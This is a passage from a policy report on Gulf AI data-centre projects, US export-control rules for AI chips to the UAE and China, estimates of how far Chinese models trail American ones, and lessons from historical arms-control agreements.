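Plentiful fuel does not guarantee enough electricity for data centres. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity for its data centres by 2030, according to *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026).

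On 8 November Humain signed two loans with a Saudi state infrastructure fund, together worth up to $667 million. The smaller loan pays for chips that draw about 25 MW, and the larger for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) takes this as a sign that grid connections are scarcer than chips. That may be true, but power lines take years to build, so a developer would start on them early even if chips were harder to get.

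### What the rulers want

Gulf rulers want something to sell after oil. In October G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The Saudi developer DataVolt is hurrying to export compute from NEOM, a vast development on the Red Sea, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026). Data centres let a country sell its energy abroad as computing power, without shipping fuel. But AI chips go out of date in a few years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades, and a Gulf exporter may need American permission to replace its chips.

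The Gulf states also want technology of their own. Abu Dhabi has developed open-weight models, including the Falcon series, but they are not at the frontier. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Those models would mostly be American, so the UAE would still depend on American technology.

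The desire for American protection is harder to document as a motive for building data centres, but the US and UAE governments clearly treat defence and technology together. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, eight months before their AI deal. Expensive American-run sites might give the United States more reason to defend the country. The former State Department official Daniel Benaim told Reuters that Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens and that the war with Iran has been an "economic earthquake" for them.

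Gulf governments would also like to keep dealing with China, which is difficult to combine with the terms on which they get American chips.

### How much is running

In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners.

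By December 2026 G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, or 4 per cent, of the announced campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal operation. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was also about to hand over a separate site in Ajman.

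Humain is at an earlier stage. The PIF is its majority owner, and the state oil company, Aramco, holds a 49 per cent stake. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describe two of its main sites. Hancock describes its plans with Nvidia and with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Project | Announced capacity | Latest reported stage |
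|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW finished, commissioning under way (December 2026) |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | Nearly ready for handover (December 2026) |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon (NEOM) | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction (September 2026) |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Seeking a contractor (October 2026) |
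| Humain and Nvidia, several phases | 84 MW | First phase due to start in late 2026, large deployments from mid-2027 |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | Announced (November 2025) |

Adding up the Saudi entries could count some capacity twice, because the Nvidia chips may go into data centers that are listed separately. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the Nvidia plan is for an unnamed American customer.

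Al-Kinani puts Saudi Arabia's operating data-centre capacity at 467 MW, 47 per cent of the total for the Middle East and North Africa. He dates this figure to early 2023, which seems too early for such a large rise from 68 MW in 2021. Even if the figure is more recent, little of that capacity is likely to have been built for frontier AI, because Humain was founded only in May 2025. The kingdom wants 3 GW by 2030, more than six times the reported figure, and 6.9 GW by 2034.

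Qatar started later. In December 2025 its new state AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The $20 billion covers several countries, so it gives little idea of how much compute Qatar itself will have.

After Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres, Emirati officials began to consider spreading the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus across the country, according to Reuters' sources. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

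### Stakes in American laboratories

Gulf money also goes directly to the companies that build frontier models. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. MGX has also invested in xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026.

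The Gulf states' minority stakes in AI laboratories give the laboratories a reason to stay on good terms with Gulf rulers, but do not let a Gulf government decide what a laboratory trains or releases. The UAE has also promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in American data centres, so Washington has a financial interest in the Gulf projects going ahead.

### How Washington controlled the chips before 2026

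In October 2023 the Biden administration extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, mainly because it feared the chips would reach China. It used an existing list of countries that raised concerns about missile technology, which included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The rules also depend on ownership, so a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even at a site in the UAE, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

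In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule. It would have let close allies buy chips almost freely, but capped the total computing power that most other countries, including the Gulf states, could import. Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Two days later Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi.

The department has never fully removed the diffusion rule. The regulations still require a licence worldwide for the most advanced chips, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), but officials enforce this only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in China. A later administration could presumably start enforcing it again without much new drafting, which is a risk for anyone planning a Gulf data centre that will take ten years to finish.

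Under the May 2025 deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced American chips, which came slowly. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 and Humain to receive up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

### The rule of July 2026

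On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. Unlike those allies, the UAE still needs a licence for advanced AI chips unless both the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
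| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the Bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless they apply for approval and get it |

State-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies. Anthropic is not on the list, although MGX is one of its investors. Saudi Arabia and Qatar got nothing from the rule, so their companies still need licences.

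G42 and Core42 will keep their access after April only if they have become American companies or the Bureau approves them again. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become majority American-owned. The UAE built up G42 as its national champion, so foreign ownership would fit badly with its aim of having its own technology. The plan suggests how much Abu Dhabi values the chips.

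The security conditions in the rule mostly concern who receives the chips. Existing American bans on dangerous end users and uses still apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The Bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also relies on the UAE's commitment to stop others from diverting or misusing American technology. But the rule includes no standard for protecting data centres from theft or hacking, and no procedure for screening customers who rent the chips over the internet. Any stricter terms G42 may have accepted are in some other agreement.

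In November the Commerce Department extended its controls to Chinese customers who rent compute abroad, which suggests that the July rule had left that route at least partly open. Officials could have used licences to attach conditions to each large shipment, but they have given up that option for approved recipients.

### Why Washington cited the war with Iran

The Bureau justified the change partly by citing the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the US–Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It did not describe that role. The UAE hosts American troops, and Iran fired missiles and drones at it in retaliation. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that by July the UAE had become more important to Washington's Iran strategy.

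Emirati officials saw an opportunity in this. They had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly after the war started, the Jerusalem Post reports. Their model was India, which received better trade terms after it became a major defence partner in 2016.

The war explains the timing of the UAE's special treatment better than the treatment itself. Israel fought alongside the United States, yet neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the UAE's new group, as Freifeld points out in another report. The UAE is also the only member of the group outside the international bodies that coordinate export controls. Money probably mattered a good deal too. The Bureau lists more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States among its reasons.

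### The critics and the replies

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt". MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had also secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

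The White House denies any conflict of interest, and CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it. That finding means little, because officials would be unlikely to mention such influence in a regulation. The promise to MGX is still odd, because the Bureau gave reasons for treating the UAE better in general but none for singling out one investment firm. This is far from proof of Warren's accusation, but it is a good reason to question Lutnick.

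Other critics worry about China. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that some fear Beijing could end up renting G42's computing power. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown it could keep a data centre secure.

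Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of this commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese) reports that an Emirati minister, Saeed Al Hajeri, presented the decision as recognition of the country's export controls. American courts and regulators could punish an American G42 more easily, which is one point in their favour. But G42 could import chips for nine months before it had to change its ownership, and Washington would struggle to get the chips back.

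Congress may still legislate on chip controls. In November, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged it to pass several bills on them, and John Moolenaar wanted them in the annual defence bill.

### Ties to China

G42 began to reduce its ties to China before the 2025 deal. By early 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and was replacing equipment from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms gear and AI chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

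Other links with China have survived. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the UAE agreed to cut AI ties. A month earlier, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a model they built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. Whether that broke the promise depends on what counts as an "AI tie", and neither government appears to have published a definition. Using a downloaded model sends no chips or money to China, so Washington may not mind much, although the Emirati model still depends on Chinese research.

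Saudi Arabia has kept closer links with China. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba has a joint cloud business with the kingdom's main telephone company. In 2024 Aramco's venture fund invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In 2025 Aramco was running models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in its own data centre.

A Gulf government gains from having both American and Chinese suppliers. It can fall back on Chinese cloud services if Washington stops approving chips, and Washington has a reason to keep approving them because the government could turn to Huawei. But American officials can demand that a company choose between the two, as they did with G42. Saudi Arabia may face more pressure to choose if it asks for the same access to American chips as the UAE.

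### Positions on military AI

The Gulf states have also kept their options open on military AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia abstained on the 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while Qatar neither opposed it nor abstained. Bahrain endorsed the American Political Declaration on military AI, but at the end of 2024 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not on the State Department's list of endorsers. All three belong to the CCW, so any of them could have blocked its November decision, but none did.

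An abstention three years ago is a poor guide to how the UAE or Saudi Arabia would treat a finished text. The UAE now has more at stake. The July rule let its armed forces obtain advanced chips without a licence and ended American restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes. The rule did not require human control over the drones, which is consistent with the American position in Geneva.

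## How large the American lead is and what it buys

To keep American AI ahead, the United States limits chip exports to the Gulf and denies China the best chips. People who favor negotiating with China disagree with those who would rather stay ahead of it about how large the American lead is and how much it matters.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to nine months behind the best publicly released American ones. The American lead in computing power and chipmaking is larger, but China may not be behind in the everyday use of AI.

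### Models

The usual way to measure the gap is to find an older American model that a new Chinese model matches, and count the months between their releases. Deciding what counts as a match is hard, because a model can be good at coding and poor at mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. On that index every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

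In April, CAISI, the US government's testing office, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI 2026). CAISI used a method from school examinations, which assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance.

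DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI also used private tests, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. It scored 44 per cent on one that involves rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. On public mathematics contests, the two models scored within a few points of each other. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are better evidence. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

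The gap seems to have narrowed over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, comparable to an American model from the previous December. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

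In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, shows how much the answer depends on the index used to compare models. K3 did very well on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was further behind the US frontier on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's broader index.

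| Source | Chinese models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyber only | 4 |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Harder tests also showed a wider gap. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in software that runs the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

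The figures in the table give the age of the American model that a Chinese one has matched, which can differ from the time China needs to match today's best. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would not equal Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after selected organisations received it in April 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in early 2026 and 8 points lower on its index. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace open-weight models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

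Gaps expressed as percentages are less useful. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported in April that the Stanford AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top models. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These numbers come from different tests and do not form a trend. A small percentage gap can also hide a large difference near the top of a scale. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on one science test and GPT-5.5 scored 96, so V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

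Public comparisons also miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited release. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, thinks the gap may really be widening because American companies hold so much back, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Reports from the autumn differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at a record low of about 3 per cent. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

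### Computing power and chips

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The comparison leaves out China's richest technology companies, such as Alibaba, and spending is an imperfect guide to how many chips a company can use.

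National totals are harder to find. AgentWiki reports an estimate that Chinese laboratories had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American ones had in mid-2023. That would put them two and a half years behind, but the same page gives the lag as eighteen months, so the estimate is only a rough indication.

Chinese chipmakers "can't get the volume", the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent, partly because American controls also cover chipmaking equipment. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, says that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, will limit Huawei to about 250,000 to 300,000 advanced chip packages in 2026. Investors have an interest in such forecasts, and the number of packages does not measure their quality. The estimate is still useful because it identifies a specific bottleneck.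 If Chinese memory production rises quickly, chip output could too.

The United States is years ahead of China in compute but so far only months ahead in models, because Chinese developers have used their chips efficiently and because it is easier to reproduce an advance than to make it first. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once. In a contest that needed millions of AI agents, the country with more chips would have an advantage even if both countries' models were equally good.

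### Use in industry and the armed forces

The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science and government. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open models reinforce the country's industrial dominance. Factories can adapt such models to their own work.

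The low price of these models also attracts foreign users. On OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many companies' models, American models cost up to 17 times as much as comparable Chinese ones, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). Wing VC reports that Chinese open-weight models now handle most of the text passing through OpenRouter. That overstates their share of the whole market, since big customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, prominent American developers are building products on Chinese models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026), Williams warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

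Military adoption is the hardest of the four to measure. CNAS judges that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept them from wide deployment. Neither country publishes how many military units use AI or what they use it for, so outsiders cannot tell which is ahead.

### Licences that China has barely used

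Export controls are meant to preserve the lead by limiting how many good chips Chinese developers can get. A company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. The Trump administration loosened the controls by licensing sales of the H200 to China, on the theory that China could safely have a chip well below the best.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By July a US trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Bessent's remark in November about a "paucity" of orders is therefore easy to misread. Records that a House committee released the day before he spoke show that American companies had applied over six months to ship more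 than 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (Arab News, 2026). The Pentagon believed some of the buyers had links to the Chinese military.

The approved total of American chips is about three times Wing VC's estimate of Huawei's output for the year, although the chips differ in kind and quality. If all the American chips had reached China, they would have greatly eased its shortage. Chinese companies evidently want them, but Beijing has held back purchases to protect its own chipmakers. Washington cannot count on this continuing, because Chinese officials could lift the block whenever they think the shortage is doing too much harm.

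### Smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

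Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and about Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that he had believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, or that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and described new Nvidia software meant to help detect it. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked why the government had allowed it.

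The testimony matters because Nvidia had a commercial reason to play the problem down. It establishes that chips are smuggled, but not how many. A few thousand would help one laboratory, while several hundred thousand would rival Huawei's production and mean that the compute estimates above are too low.

### Copying through model outputs

Besides chips, American AI capabilities can reach China through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large-scale attempts to distill their models, and Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, distillation is probably only part of the reason Chinese models do so well with less compute.

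Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies are presenting distillation, a widely accepted technique in the industry, as theft. Distillation in general is widely accepted, but the American complaint is about developers who collect answers from a rival's model in breach of that model's terms of use. The White House issued a memorandum against the practice in April, and the leading companies have begun to coordinate their defences.

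scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 Chinese laboratories had gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Large-scale distillation would explain this, but so would the ease of following a leader, or heavy training on the skills that the index rewards.

### Do the controls work?

The shortage of compute is the best evidence that export controls hold back Chinese laboratories. Chan blames the controls and limited capital, and the 3.4 million chips in the American applications suggest how much more compute the laboratories would use if they could. But the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to get more out of the hardware they had. DW describes how they turned to cheap open models built on "good enough" technology. Brookings gives the example of Moonshot, which trained a model to work with less precise numbers so that it would run faster on less hardware.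 The controls also guarantee customers for Huawei, which might otherwise struggle to sell chips that are worse than Nvidia's.

Both effects are probably real, but a shortage of chips hurts China at once, while a domestic chip industry, which China wanted before the controls existed, takes years to build. The controls therefore help the United States most in the next few years and less after that. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them, so any estimate of how many months they have added to the lead is a guess.

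### Could a few months be decisive?

A lead of a few months would decide the contest only if AI sped up its own development. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the pace of research. By the time China reaches the same point, American researchers will have made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace. If China then speeds up in the same way, it is still eight months behind, but the difference in ability is three times as large. The lead becomes decisive if, within those eight months, the United States gains something that prevents China from catching up, as the dominance argument assumes.

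The speed-up would continue if better AI made researchers faster by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Otherwise it would fade. METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI abilities, published notes on this question in the summer of 2026, one of which argued that AI had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The evidence for such numbers is still thin. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people judge their own speed-up badly. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration.

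Revenue is another indirect sign. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate reflects one fast-growing company, Anthropic, becoming a larger share of the total.

If AI-run research takes off, the lead in compute will matter more than the lead in models, because the country with more chips can run more AI systems doing research. This is the best argument for strict chip controls, and it holds whether Kimi K3 was two months behind or five.

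### Armed forces adopt slowly

A model gives an army an advantage only after the army has tested it, connected it to its own data, trained people to use it and changed its plans, which often takes large organisations years. Suppose, using invented figures, that the American armed forces need 30 months to put a new model into service and China's need 22. An eight-month American lead in the laboratory would then be gone by the time either force used the technology. A general might therefore care more about procurement than about benchmarks. On this view, a lead of some months is of little use in a conventional war, and the United States would lose little by giving up part of it in a bargain.

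Cyberattacks are an important exception, because an intelligence agency can use a better model within days, without building any equipment. The Chrome tests show how much difference a few months can make. But CAISI and the British institute found Chinese models close behind in cyber, so the advantage may not last long.

### Time for safety

A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for it, and there is some sign that American companies do. scaling01 thinks their more thorough safety testing might account for a month of the apparent gap, and that they may be holding back their strongest models partly because of legal uncertainty over cyber and weapons risks.

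How long American developers could pause depends on where Chinese progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide it into homegrown ability and ability derived from the United States, such as through smuggled chips and distillation. The earlier example, in which six months of testing cut an eight-month lead to two, holds if all Chinese progress is homegrown. If half of it depends on new American models, the same pause would shorten the lead by only three months, to five. The lead would shrink by more than that at first, since Chinese developers could keep learning from models already released. tilmanr and Schaeffer give priority to stopping distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

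Stricter controls on copying could therefore serve people who want to slow down as well as people who want to win.

### Bargaining now, later or never

Each policy makes sense under different findings.

| If the evidence showed that... | it would favour... |
|---|---|
| The gap stays under a year however strict the controls are | Bargaining now, because waiting brings no extra leverage |
| AI-run research is close and the winner might lose control of it | Bargaining now, before either side reaches that point |
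| Closing loopholes widens the gap to 18 months or more | Bargaining later, from greater strength |
| AI-run research would give the leader lasting dominance, and it could keep control | Never accepting limits, from the leader's point of view |
| AI progress is levelling off and the dangers are modest | Never accepting costly limits, though an incident channel would still be cheap |

The record so far fits the first row best. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and on Epoch AI's index the American lead has never exceeded 14 months and has averaged seven. McGuire, who wants to bargain later, could fairly answer that the controls have leaked throughout, so nobody has tested strict ones. Washington's new limits from November are a partial test. If Chinese models are 12 months behind by the end of 2027, his case for waiting will look much stronger. If they are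 still six months behind, it will be hard to argue that another year of pressure would improve the terms.

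## What past arms control shows

Waiting for better terms makes sense only if rivals can reach an agreement and keep it, which they seldom do. Governments usually build the weapons they want, even when both sides would save money by agreeing not to. Most of the exceptions involved weapons that were easy to see or that nobody badly wanted. Large data centres are somewhat easy to see, but AI weapons are hard to see, and some governments badly want them.

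### Why rivals rarely limit their weapons

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, because a country could prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who checks that an air base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side in a war. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

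Saddam Hussein had ended Iraq's banned weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what inspectors learned to do so. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might arm in secret while another watches with its own spies and satellites. With simplified symbols, a deal without inspectors can hold if

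d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c

p is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and q is the chance that the watcher detects the work if it doesn't produce the weapon. S is what the two countries jointly gain from the deal. G is the cheater's gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and losing the deal. c is the cost of the secret work, and d, as before, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The left side is what the cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

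Weapons that are slow to develop are much easier to limit than those that can be developed quickly. For example, when d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and c = 0.1, and a round of work has a 10 per cent chance of success (p), the watcher needs just over a 10 per cent chance of detecting it to deter cheating. The required chance of detection rises to 31 per cent when p is 20 per cent, and to 91 per cent when p is 40 per cent. When p is 50 per cent, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because it too often comes too late.

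The model also assumes that everyone learns of the new weapon once it exists, because its owner wants to use it in bargaining. A government that had secretly trained a powerful AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for instance to break into foreign networks, and would be even harder to deter.

Civilian uses can make the trade-off worse in two ways. If the military version of a technology looks like the civilian one, inspectors have to examine it closely. If armies and businesses use the technology widely, close inspection reveals a great deal. The historical record roughly fits this pattern.

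| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits, checked by satellite | Battleships: limits, checked by ordinary intelligence |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: limits, with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Most military AI belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and both will soon use such models for nearly everything.

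*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity and divides the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Countries want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it, each side can see whether the other complies, and few countries need to agree.

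Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually held better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, for example, governments tried to regulate submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, but gave up once they were fighting. This suggests that deployment norms such as Bessent's, which would allow AI in some military operations but not others, may not hold. They also find that it has mattered little whether an agreement was legally binding, because fear of retaliation restrained governments more than law did. These patterns do not prove what caused success, because the two scholars judged the cases themselves and countries tend to sign limits they already find easy.

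### What each side could see for itself

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. Britain and the United States were allowed equal tonnage, Japan 60% of that amount, and France and Italy 35% each. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about one from its own sources.

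Talks on armies and air forces failed in the same period. Factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The naval limits lasted 14 years. Japan had long resented its smaller share, and in 1936 it let them expire. A country that is behind may accept an unequal limit, as McGuire expects China to do, but it has a strong reason to leave once it thinks it can catch up.

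The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) stopped them from building new launchers for intercontinental missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each country see more for itself. The missiles had also become easier to recognise, because both countries now put them in underground silos while civilian rockets still took off from open pads. A treaty on AI could similarly make prohibited training easier to recognise by confining large training runs to declared sites, as MIRI's draft would.

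The United States and the Soviet Union did not need the same motive to agree on arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three possible aims, which are disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. It shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, citing missile threats from Iran and North Korea.

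### When inspectors were needed

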